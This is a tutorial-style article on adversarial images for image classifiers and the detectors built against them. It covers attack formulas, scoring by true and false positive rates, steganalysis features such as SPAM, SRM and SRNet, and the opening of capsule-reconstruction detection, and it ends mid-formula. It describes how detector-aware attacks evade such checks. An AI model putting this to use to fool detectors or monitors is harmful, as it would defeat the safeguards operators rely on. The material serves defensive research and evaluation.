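# Detecting adversarial images: steganalysis detectors, capsule-reconstruction detectors and the attacks that evade them

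## Adversarial images, detectors and how detectors are scored

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, gives it the wrong label. The alteration is often too faint for a person to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known example, in which a weak pattern of noise changes the label of a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". One response is to build classifiers that label such images correctly. Another is to add a detector, a test that accepts or rejects an image before anyone uses the classifier's label. Some detectors use measurements from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Others use a capsule network, a neural network that can redraw its input from the class it has predicted, and reject the input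 when the redrawn image matches it poorly.

### The altered image

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, one number per pixel, to get

x′ = x + δ, with f(x′) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation bound ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance ‖·‖. Without a bound the problem would be meaningless, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the label "dog" would be correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) states the assumption behind the bound, which is that a small change under the chosen distance does not change the image's true class.

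The literature mostly uses two distances to measure perturbations. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose an image has four grey pixels, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing every pixel by 0.03 gives an L∞ distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. Changing only one pixel, by 0.06, gives 0.06 for both distances. The two perturbations are equally large in L2, but only the first is within an L∞ bound of ε = 0.05.

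The gap widens with the size of the image. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, about the same L2 as turning eight pixels from black to white.

Bounds need careful reading because papers use different pixel scales. Most scale pixels from 0 to 1, where the common L∞ bound of 0.031 is the same as 8/256, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Others keep the integers from 0 to 255 and would write that bound as 8. The effect of a bound also depends on the images. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit under an L∞ change of 0.3, whereas a change of 0.2 makes most images in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) unrecognisable. A change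 of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey. Neither distance measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but they use them because everyone else does.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter to a classifier by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, weights averaging 0.05 in size and ε = 0.1, the total rises by 3.9, although each pixel changes by only 0.1. Random noise of the same size changes the total far less because its effects mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough for the same reasoning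 to apply. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect a sort of "accidental steganography", in which the model's output depends on a weak signal aligned with its weights rather than on much stronger signals.

### The standard attacks

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label t, which is harder to achieve. The difference matters most when there are many similar classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one dog breed to another. Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against than targeted ones.

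Most of the attacks below use the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier's output for the image x fits the label y, and training reduces it. The gradient with respect to the image shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel's value would raise the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-size step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)). Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) also gives the targeted version, in which the attacker subtracts the step and uses the loss for the target label t. FGSM takes little compute and is rather crude. Its inventors meant it to show how linear neural networks are, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test of a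 defence.

The basic iterative method (BIM), also called the iterative gradient sign method (IGSM), repeats the step at a smaller size and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, it clips the pixels so that none differs from its original value by more than ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale and chose the number of steps by a rule that gives ten for ε = 8.

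Projected gradient descent (PGD) differs from BIM only in starting from a random point within the bound, so testing a detector against both shows little more than testing it against one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this form of PGD standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, found that the runs ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

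*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the boundaries between classes by flat surfaces, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes, without a fixed ε. Its perturbations were about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on ImageNet. The attack is untargeted only, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code.

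The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small perturbation, but treats the search as an optimisation. In its L2 form it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(highest score of any other class − score of class t, −κ).

The first term keeps the image close to the original, and the second falls as the score for the target class t rises relative to the other classes' scores. The constant c, chosen by search, balances the two terms. κ sets how far the target's score must exceed every other score before the second term stops falling. At κ = 0 the image is barely classified as t, and larger values produce a more confident misclassification but require a larger perturbation.

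The size of the perturbation is the informative measure for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, because an attack that can change an image as much as it needs should nearly always succeed. Attacks limited to a fixed ε sometimes fail. Kurakin and colleagues say that none of their methods guarantees a wrong label, but they still call every image the methods produce "adversarial". Many papers on detectors use the word in the same looser sense, which affects the detectors' scores.

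### Adding a detector

A detector is a second function that runs alongside the classifier. It typically computes a suspicion score d(x) from the image or from the classifier's internal activity, then compares that score with a threshold θ. If d(x) exceeds θ, the system rejects the image; otherwise it returns the classifier's label f(x).

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats a classifier and its detector as one classifier with an extra output, "reject". He calls this system robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε of x. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would count as robust.

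The definition shows why detection looked easier than correct classification. A classifier that labels every altered version correctly already satisfies the definition without rejecting anything, so allowing rejection only adds ways to succeed. A detector can reject the "gibbon" as altered without working out that it is a panda. Carlini and Wagner (2017), surveying the field in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, knew of no defence that could label adversarial images correctly, and said this was why researchers had turned to detection. The early detection results did not survive their scrutiny. Researchers also hoped that an attack leaves some trace that natural images lack.

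### What the attacker knows

A claim that a detector works means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is a targeted or untargeted error, and the capability is usually the bound ε. Most disagreements about detectors concern what the attacker knows.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, so a common method is to train a substitute model and attack that instead. The resulting images often fool the target model too.

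A separate matter is whether the attacker takes the detector into account. An unaware attack aims at the classifier alone. A detector-aware attack, which many papers call an adaptive attack, aims to fool the classifier and the detector together, for instance by adding a penalty for detection to the quantity that the attack minimises. In their 2017 survey Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers:

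| Attacker | Has the classifier's parameters | Knows the type of detector | Has the detector's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge (unaware) | yes | no | no |
| Limited knowledge (aware, black-box) | yes, if the detector is a separate model | yes | no |
| Perfect knowledge (aware, white-box) | yes | yes | yes |

The first row often causes confusion. An attack can be white-box with respect to the classifier and still ignore the detector, so a paper may truthfully report that its detector catches "white-box attacks" even though no attacker has tried to evade it.

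Carlini and colleagues call testing a detector against attackers unaware of it an "absolute bare-minimum". They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows everything about how it works except a replaceable secret such as a key. Failing the test is informative, because a detector that misses unaware attackers is unlikely to catch those who try to evade it. Passing shows much less. Athalye and colleagues add that one working attack refutes a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists.

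### True positives, false positives and the threshold

Researchers score a detector by running it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary images and counting the outcomes. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector rejects. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary images that it wrongly rejects. *RAID* (2020), a paper on one such detector, gives the usual formulas:

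true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN),

where TP and FN count the adversarial images that the detector rejected and accepted, and FP and TN do the same for ordinary ones.

Both rates depend on θ. Lowering it rejects more adversarial images but also more ordinary ones, so either rate can be made to look good if the other is not reported. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the two rates against each other for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. However, the AUC averages over many thresholds that nobody would use, and Carlini and Wagner advise reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial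 Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) uses a looser threshold. It sets θ at the 95th percentile of the scores of ordinary validation images, which makes the false positive rate on those images 5%.

### Attacks that fail anyway

The true positive rate has a further weakness. If "adversarial" covers every image that an attack produced, the rate gives credit for rejecting images that would have done no harm. Qin and colleagues therefore use two other scores. The success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels as the attacker wants. The undetected rate is the share that the classifier mislabels in this way and that the detector also accepts. For N targeted attacks,

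success rate = (1/N) × number of images with f(x′) = t,

undetected rate = (1/N) × number of images with f(x′) = t and d(x′) ≤ θ.

For untargeted attacks the condition f(x′) = t becomes f(x′) ≠ y.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images and only 30 of them fool the classifier. That 3% is the success rate Qin and colleagues measured for targeted FGSM against a capsule network on MNIST. Now imagine a detector that rejects 900 of the 1,000, a true positive rate of 90%. If the 100 accepted images include all 30 successful ones, the undetected rate is 3% and the detector has stopped nothing that mattered. If they include none, the undetected rate is 0% and the detector has stopped every successful attack. The true positive rate is 90% in both cases. (In the actual experiment the undetected rate was 0%.)

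A low undetected rate can also be misleading if the attack was weak. An undetected rate of 2% is impressive when 99% of the attacks fooled the classifier, but poor when only 4% did, because half of the successful attacks then went undetected. Dividing the undetected rate by the success rate separates the detector's contribution from the classifier's. Both figures still have to be reported with the false positive rate, since a detector that rejects every image has an undetected rate of zero.

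Each of these rates describes only how a detector performs against one attack at one strength. An attacker can also make several attempts. If each altered image had an independent 5% chance of fooling the classifier and passing the detector, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance that at least one succeeded.

### When attacks are rare

Whether a false positive rate of 5% is tolerable depends on how many of the incoming images are attacks. If a service receives one million images, 100 of them adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 95 of the attacks and wrongly rejects 49,995 of the other 999,900 images. About one in 527 of the 50,090 rejected images is an attack.

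Cutting the false positive rate to 1% while still catching 95 attacks would leave 9,999 false alarms, or roughly 105 for every attack caught. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. On a test set split evenly between attacked and ordinary images, the original detector would look excellent because 95% of its alarms would be correct. Accuracy can be just as misleading, because a detector that accepted all of the million images would be right 99.99% of the time.

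The best threshold therefore depends on how likely an attack is. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave theirs at the 95th percentile without tuning it. The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a rejection only sends the picture to a human reviewer and a missed attack would be disastrous, 50,000 false alarms might be acceptable. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are very rare and each does modest harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary images may be too much.

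## How steganalysis detectors are built

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary-looking carrier, such as a photograph, so that nobody suspects it is there. Encryption protects a message's content, but its scrambled output can invite scrutiny, as Kheddar, Hemis and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types* (2023). Steganalysts look for hidden messages and, if possible, extract them. A detector of adversarial images needs only the first step, deciding whether someone has altered the image.

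### How a hidden message disturbs an image

A simple way to hide a message in an image is to store it in the least significant bit (LSB) of each pixel. This is the last binary digit of the pixel's value, which ranges from 0 to 255, and it is 0 for even values and 1 for odd ones. To store a 1 in a pixel with the value 100, the sender changes the value to 101, and to store a 0 she leaves it alone. The recipient then reads the message from the last digits. This method, called LSB replacement, is easy to detect because even values can only go up and odd values can only go down. LSB matching removes this asymmetry by randomly adding or subtracting 1 whenever the last digit doesn't match the message. Both methods change a pixel by at most 1, but LSB matching is much harder to detect, as Pevný, Bas and Fridrich explain in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* (2010).

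One method of detecting LSB matching relies on how cameras make pictures. The noise in a raw sensor reading is largely independent of the scene and varies independently from one pixel to the next. The camera then fills in missing colour values from nearby pixels, reduces noise, corrects colours and applies filters. These steps mix neighbouring pixels, so the noise left in the finished photograph is related from one pixel to the next. LSB matching adds noise that has no such relation, which invisibly weakens the dependence between neighbours.

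An adversarial perturbation, like a message hidden by steganography, makes small changes to many pixels. Two 2018 papers proposed using steganalysis to detect these changes: *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, by Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, and *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues.

Some attacks should be easier to detect than a hidden message. Pevný and colleagues tested messages of half a bit per pixel. At that rate, LSB matching uses half of the pixels, and about half of those already have the right last bit, so it changes roughly a quarter of the pixels, each by 1. FGSM with ε = 2 on the same scale changes nearly every pixel by 2. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack make smaller changes, so they leave fainter traces.

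This argument only partly applies to adversarial images. Hidden messages add noise that is independent of the picture, whereas an attacker computes a perturbation from both the picture and the classifier, so it may not look like noise. If the perturbation changed neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, it would leave most of the dependence between them intact.

### "Accidental steganography"

Liu and colleagues credit the idea to Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that adversarial images are a sort of "accidental steganography". Goodfellow and colleagues used the phrase to explain why linear models are so easily misled, not to discuss detection. In steganographic terms, they compared the classifier to the recipient, who reads a message that others overlook. They did not mention a third party searching for the message, or the statistics of neighbouring pixels, in that passage.

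*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) stays closer to the original sense of steganography. It describes a linear layer, called a steganogram decoder, that leaves natural images unaffected but turns specially perturbed ones into chosen target pictures, so the perturbation is literally a hidden message. The case for using steganalysis therefore rests on the argument about neighbouring pixels and gets little support from the famous phrase.

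### How an attacker differs from a steganographer

Schöttle and colleagues stress that the steganalyst and the steganographer have different goals. The steganalyst has to separate unaltered images from images containing messages, while the steganographer tries to make their distributions too similar to tell apart. Nature and cameras determine the distribution of unaltered images, but the steganographer shapes the distribution of altered ones by choosing how to embed her messages. Modern embedding methods therefore estimate how conspicuous a change to each pixel would be and put the changes where they are least conspicuous.

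An attacker on a classifier works with two existing classes, such as pandas and gibbons, and pushes an image from one across the classifier's boundary into the other. An unaware attack succeeds as soon as the label changes, whether or not the result has the statistics of a natural photograph. Schöttle and colleagues inferred that detection and robust classification should complement each other. A larger ε lets the attacker push the image further across the boundary, which makes it harder to label correctly, but it also moves the pixels further from the values predicted from their neighbours.

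The contrast applies to an attacker who ignores the detector. An attacker who has to evade it must also make his images statistically inconspicuous, which makes his problem much more like the steganographer's.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, add that embedding a message is random, while an attack is deterministic. Two different messages hidden in the same photograph almost certainly produce different images, but repeating an attack on that photograph produces the same perturbation, except with PGD, which starts from a random point. A defender can therefore run the attack to learn which pixels it tends to change.

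### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Schöttle and colleagues built their detector from one of the oldest ideas in steganalysis, which is to predict each pixel from the eight around it and see how far the prediction misses. They multiply the surrounding pixels by these coefficients and add up the results:

| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| level | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
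| below | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The coefficients add up to 1, so the prediction is exact in a flat area. It is also exact on a steady ramp of brightness and along a perfectly straight horizontal or vertical edge. The difference between the pixel's actual value xᵢ and its predicted value x̂ᵢ is the residual. The detector's score is a weighted average of the residuals over all n pixels:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), with wᵢ proportional to 1/(5 + σᵢ²),

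where σᵢ² is the variance of the pixels surrounding pixel i. The weights favour smooth areas, where a prediction is more trustworthy, over busy texture.

The weights also matter because, if they were equal, the residuals caused by changing a pixel would cancel out. Suppose every pixel in a flat grey area is 100, and one is raised to 108. Its own residual is 8, since its neighbours still predict 100. The change also alters the predictions for those neighbours, so the four that share a side with it get residuals of −4 and the four at its corners get residuals of 2. With equal weights, the total would be 8 − 16 + 8 = 0. The same happens for every change away from the image's borders, because changing a pixel shifts its own residual by one amount and the sum of its neighbours' residuals by the opposite amount.

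With the actual weights, the altered pixel has a weight of 1/5 because its surroundings are flat. Each neighbour has a weight of 1/12 because its surroundings include the altered pixel, which raises their variance to 7. The total becomes 8/5 − 16/12 + 8/12, or about 0.93. Lowering the pixel by 8 would give −0.93, so a perturbation that raises and lowers pixels about equally can cancel much of its own effect on the score. MNIST digits may suit the method unusually well because most of their pixels are black, and an attack can only brighten a black pixel.

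Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among the 50,000 unaltered MNIST images in their training set, so none of those images was a false positive. They found that attacks on a classifier trained to resist adversarial images were harder to detect, because the perturbations changed more pixels more uniformly and each altered pixel's value was easier to predict from its altered neighbours. They presented the detector as a proof of concept, and Bonnet and colleagues call it rudimentary.

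### SPAM: counting runs of differences

Reducing the residuals to a single average discards most of their information. SPAM, a method by Pevný and colleagues named after their paper's title, instead records how often particular patterns of differences occur in an image and uses a trained classifier to evaluate those frequencies.

Pevný and colleagues' detector works with the differences between neighbouring pixel values. Counting the pairs of values themselves would involve 65,536 combinations on the 0–255 scale, many of which, such as pure black beside pure white, hardly ever occur. The counts would also depend heavily on what the picture shows. There are only 511 possible differences, from −255 to 255. These can replace the pairs because the team found, in about 10,700 photographs, that the difference between neighbouring pixels depends very little on their brightness, except among the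 brightest pixels. Subtracting a neighbour also removes most of the picture's content, which changes slowly from pixel to pixel, and leaves the noise. The team tried more elaborate filters, but none was consistently better.

For the direction from left to right, the difference at row i and column j is

D(i, j) = X(i, j) − X(i, j + 1),

where X is the image. SPAM then asks how likely each difference is, given the two before it:

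P[D(i, j + 2) = a | D(i, j + 1) = b, D(i, j) = c].

This kind of model is a second-order Markov chain, meaning that the next value depends only on the previous two. With all 511 possible differences, it would have more than 130 million probabilities. SPAM keeps only the cases in which a, b and c all lie between −T and T, with T = 3, so each has seven possible values and 7³ = 343 probabilities remain.

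The method repeats the calculation in eight directions: left, right, up, down and the four diagonals. It averages the four horizontal and vertical tables into one and the four diagonal tables into another, because it assumes that mirroring or flipping a natural image does not change its statistics. The two averaged tables have 343 entries each, giving 686 features, the numbers the classifier receives for each image.

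Pevný and colleagues also tested simpler first-order chains, in which each difference depends only on the one before it. Widening their range from T = 4 to T = 8 raised the feature count from 162 to 578 without improving accuracy. The second-order features with T = 3 performed best, so longer patterns of small differences helped detection more than information about large ones.

Suppose five neighbouring pixels have the values 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104, and an attack alternately adds and subtracts 1. The table shows how this changes the differences between adjacent pixels, and how adding and subtracting 2 would change them.

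| Perturbation | Pixels | Differences, left minus right | Runs of three differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | (−1, −1, −1) twice |
| +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 | 101, 100, 103, 102, 105 | 1, −3, 1, −3 | (1, −3, 1) and (−3, 1, −3) |
| +2, −2, +2, −2, +2 | 102, 99, 104, 101, 106 | 3, −5, 3, −5 | none within the range |

Without the perturbation, both runs fall in the bin (−1, −1, −1), which represents a smooth ramp. The perturbation of size 1 moves one run to the bin (1, −3, 1) and the other to (−3, 1, −3), both of which represent a zigzag. The change is much easier to see in the differences than in the pixels, because when two neighbours move by 1 in opposite directions, the difference between them changes by 2. With the perturbation of size 2, every run contains a −5 and falls outside SPAM's range, so the detector can detect only that smooth runs have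 become rarer.

A zigzag across five pixels doesn't show that an image is adversarial, since natural images contain zigzags too. The features become informative when an image has enough runs to estimate the probabilities. A typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 49,504 horizontal runs, about 144 for each of the 343 bins. An MNIST digit has only 700, about two per bin, and most of them lie in the uniform black background. Liu and colleagues say their method performs less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for this reason.

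SPAM also assumes that pixel values are whole numbers. Most attacks compute fractional values, and Bonnet and colleagues point out that an attacker has to round them to produce an actual image. Against some very vulnerable classifiers, the perturbation is so weak that rounding destroys part of it and the attack fails. A realistic test should therefore round the images before passing them to either the classifier or the detector.

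### The spatial rich model

SPAM uses one simple predictor of a pixel's value, the value of its neighbour. The spatial rich model (SRM), which Fridrich and Kodovský introduced in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (2012), combines many predictors, so a change that one misses may show up in another.

According to Liu and colleagues, SRM uses 45 predictors. The linear ones estimate a pixel by a weighted sum of its neighbours, much as Schöttle and colleagues' filter does. For instance, predicting each pixel as the average of its left and right neighbours gives residuals of zero for the three inner pixels of the ramp 100, 101, 102, 103, 104. After the perturbation of size 1, those residuals become −2, 2 and −2. One of the larger filters uses all 24 other pixels in a five-by-five square.

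The non-linear predictors take the smallest or largest of up to five linear residuals. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, its right neighbour 101 and the pixel below it 90. Subtracting each neighbour from the pixel gives residuals of −1 (the minimum) and 10 (the maximum). Near an edge in the picture, one neighbour often predicts the pixel well and another badly, and taking the minimum or maximum separates the two cases.

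SRM then quantises the residuals. It divides each one by a step size q, rounds the result to a whole number and limits it to the range −T to T. With T = 2, every residual becomes −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. A larger q makes the scale coarser but extends it to larger residuals, so SRM repeats the process with several step sizes.

Finally, SRM counts how often each combination of four neighbouring residuals occurs, whereas SPAM measures how likely one difference is after two others. SRM's counts form a fourth-order co-occurrence matrix, which has 5⁴ = 625 cells when T = 2. Combining the matrices for all the predictors and step sizes yields 34,671 features, about 50 times as many as SPAM has, so each image takes much longer to process. DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a collection of code from the group at Binghamton University that developed SRM, divides the features into 106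 submodels.

### Weighting the pixels an attack is likely to change

SPAM and SRM treat all parts of an image alike. Given an estimate of where an attack is likely to change the image, a detector could give those places more weight. Steganalysts had already used this idea against steganographers who favour certain pixels, and DDE Lab's collection includes maxSRM, a version of SRM based on it. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to adversarial images with a "modification probability map", which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1.

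The way they compute the map depends on the attack:

- For FGSM and its iterative version, they choose L target classes at random and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss for each one. They take the gradient's absolute value at every pixel, rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, and average the L results.
- For Carlini-Wagner, they run the whole attack against L target classes, rescale the size of the change at each pixel, and average.
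- For DeepFool, which is untargeted, they run the attack once and use the rescaled changes.

The detector does not have the original image, so it must compute the map from the image it receives, which may already be adversarial. The method works only if the attack barely changes the map. Liu and colleagues report that the maps of an image and its adversarial version are quite similar, and illustrate this with one example.

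In the enhanced version of SRM, a group of four residuals no longer adds 1 to its cell in the co-occurrence matrix. It adds the largest of the four map values instead. If these are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the group adds 0.9, so a single pixel that the attack is likely to change is enough to make the group count. The enhanced version of SPAM multiplies the four values, which gives 0.0054. Under that rule one unlikely pixel nearly silences the whole group. (The paper's formula multiplies a probability for the entire image by the map values of four particular pixels. It makes sense only if the weighting applies to each run before the runs are added up.)

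Liu and colleagues reason that an attack is more likely to modify pixels with larger gradients. This reasoning fits Carlini-Wagner better than FGSM. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the same ε, so the map shows how much each pixel matters to the classifier but gives little information about which pixels changed. Carlini-Wagner changes different pixels by different amounts, and the map improved SPAM most against this attack.

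The map also takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues set L to 100, so each image needs 100 gradient computations for the FGSM map, or 100 runs of the many-step Carlini-Wagner attack. Mapping their 25,000 training images and one attacked copy of each would take five million Carlini-Wagner runs. The defender also needs the classifier's parameters to compute the gradients, whereas plain SPAM and SRM need only the image.

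Liu and colleagues train a separate detector for each attack. They suggest running several detectors side by side, since a defender would not know which attack to expect. This would increase false alarms. If four detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, independently of one another, a system that rejected every flagged image would reject about 18.5% of ordinary images.

### Turning the features into a decision

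The last step is a classifier that learns from examples to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones by their features, whether there are 686 or 34,671 of them. Pevný and colleagues used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Support vector machines become very slow to train with tens of thousands of features and many training images.

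Liu and colleagues use an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants, a method the Binghamton group developed for steganalysis. A Fisher linear discriminant computes a score as a weighted sum of the features. Its weights put the average scores of the two classes as far apart as possible, relative to the spread of scores within each class. Calculating these weights requires measuring how every pair of features varies together, which for SRM's 34,671 features means a table of 1.2 billion entries.

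The ensemble avoids the large table by training many small discriminants, each on a random selection of k features. *Steganalysis in high dimensions* (Kodovský and Fridrich, 2011) gives typical values of k between 300 and 3,000. With k = 1,000, each discriminant's table has one million entries. The ensemble contains perhaps 30 to 150 discriminants, and each votes on whether the image is altered. A single discriminant is fairly weak, but because they use different features they tend to make different mistakes, and a majority vote cancels many of these.

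The method sets k and the number of discriminants automatically. Each discriminant trains on a random sample of the training images, and the method uses the images left out to estimate the ensemble's error on unseen images. It then picks the settings with the lowest estimated error. By default, it counts false alarms and missed detections equally and assumes that half of all images are altered. A service that rarely receives an attack would have to require more votes before rejecting an image.

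In its guide to the software, DDE Lab names speed as the ensemble's main advantage. The ensemble is as accurate as a support vector machine with a linear boundary, or slightly more so, and may be slightly less accurate than one with a curved boundary. *Is ensemble classifier needed for steganalysis in high-dimensional feature spaces?* reports that a single linear discriminant can perform as well as the ensemble with suitable regularisation, a technique that keeps the weights from fitting chance patterns in the training data. This finding challenges researchers' long-held assumption that voting gives the ensemble a curved boundary.

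The choice of classifier affects security as well as speed. Standard attacks follow gradients, but rounding, counting and voting provide no useful ones because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the outcome unchanged. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2018 that nobody could directly apply such attacks to their detector, but in the version published in 2019 they said only that doing so would be hard. The weaker claim is reasonable because, if one linear score can replace the vote, an attacker can target a fairly simple quantity, even if he has to approximate the steps leading up to it.

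### SRNet: learning the residuals

SPAM and SRM depend on hand-designed filters. In the late 2010s steganalysts increasingly turned to convolutional neural networks, which also slide small filters over an image but learn the filters' coefficients from examples. At first most of these networks kept some hand-made parts. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2019) describes one that begins with 30 fixed filters taken from SRM. *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (Boroumand, Chen and Fridrich, 2019) introduces SRNet, a network designed to use as few hand-made parts as possible. SRNet receives the pixels directly and learns its own residuals.

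SRNet uses two different ideas that are both called "residual". In steganalysis, a residual is what remains of a pixel's value after subtracting a prediction of it. In neural networks, residual learning means adding a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn how the desired output differs from the input.

*Device (In)Dependence of Deep Learning-based Image Age Approximation* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2024) describes the network as a sequence of twelve blocks. The first two apply three-by-three filters. The next five apply further filters and add each block's input to its output. These seven blocks keep the image at full resolution. The next four reduce the resolution step by step, and the twelfth averages each of its filtered images to a single number. A final layer converts these numbers into the probability that the image is unaltered and the probability that it is altered.

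The seven blocks at full resolution are the most distinctive part of the design. Networks that recognise objects usually shrink the image early by pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their average or maximum. Pooling saves memory and makes the network less sensitive to an object's exact position, but it also smooths out the fine noise that a steganalysis network needs to detect.

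Pooling can erase a perturbation completely, as the ramp of pixels shows. Averaging the first four pixels in pairs turns 100, 101, 102, 103 into 100.5 and 102.5. The perturbation of size 1 changes the pixels to 101, 100, 103, 102, but the averages stay the same. A network that began by pooling in this way would produce the same output for both, however well it was trained. If a filter first measures the differences between neighbours and the network then discards their signs, averaging does much less harm, because the zigzag now appears as larger values that no longer cancel. SRNet therefore pools only after its early blocks have extracted the noise.

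Chaumont compares the early filters of steganalysis networks to the banks of filters in rich models, which the networks replaced. The later stages differ more, because a rich model counts combinations of residuals while a network repeatedly combines the outputs of many filters. Training also adjusts all of the network's filters together with the final decision.

Learning the filters takes more data. Chaumont says that a network with fixed filters can be trained on about 4,000 pairs of unaltered and altered images, whereas SRNet needs more than 15,000 pairs and carefully chosen starting values. Bonnet and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to train SRNet to detect adversarial images, and they regarded SPAM and SRM as outdated by then. But anyone with SRNet's parameters can compute gradients through it, so it lacks the protection that Liu and colleagues had counted on.

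A network that learns its own features may learn the wrong ones. Jöchl and Uhl trained SRNet to tell older from newer photographs taken by the same camera, hoping it would pick up traces of the sensor's ageing. These traces should differ between cameras, but for two of the 14 training cameras, the network was most accurate on photographs from a different camera of the same model. They came to doubt that the network had learned only about age. A network trained on adversarial images could similarly learn some accidental difference between its two sets of examples.

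Hand-made features do not remove that risk. A detector trained on images from one source often does worse on images from another, a problem steganalysts call cover-source mismatch. Chaumont writes that neither neural networks nor rich models can cope with it. Pevný and colleagues warn that accuracy varies greatly with the source, and that noisy images such as scanned photographs are much harder than JPEG-compressed ones, in which compression has removed much of the natural noise.

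## How capsule-reconstruction detectors are built

Steganalysis detectors examine how neighbouring pixels relate to one another, whatever the picture shows. A capsule-reconstruction detector checks whether the picture fits the label the network gives it. If the network labels an image as a 3, the image should match the network's reconstruction of it as a 3. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton proposed this test in *DARCCC* (2018), using a capsule network they had introduced a year earlier to recognise digits more accurately.

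### From pixels to capsules

A unit in an ordinary neural network outputs a single number. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), the length of the vector represents the probability that an object or part is present. Its direction represents the pose parameters, which describe what the object looks like, including its position, size, slant and stroke thickness.

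The capsule network for MNIST begins with a convolutional layer of 256 filters, each covering nine by nine pixels. The next layer contains 1,152 primary capsules, 32 at each point of a six-by-six grid, and each outputs eight numbers. The last layer has ten digit capsules, one for each digit, and each outputs a vector of 16 numbers. The network labels the image with the digit whose capsule outputs the longest vector.

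Each primary capsule contributes a "vote" to every digit capsule. A vote is a prediction of the digit capsule's output:

û(j|i) = W(i, j) u(i),

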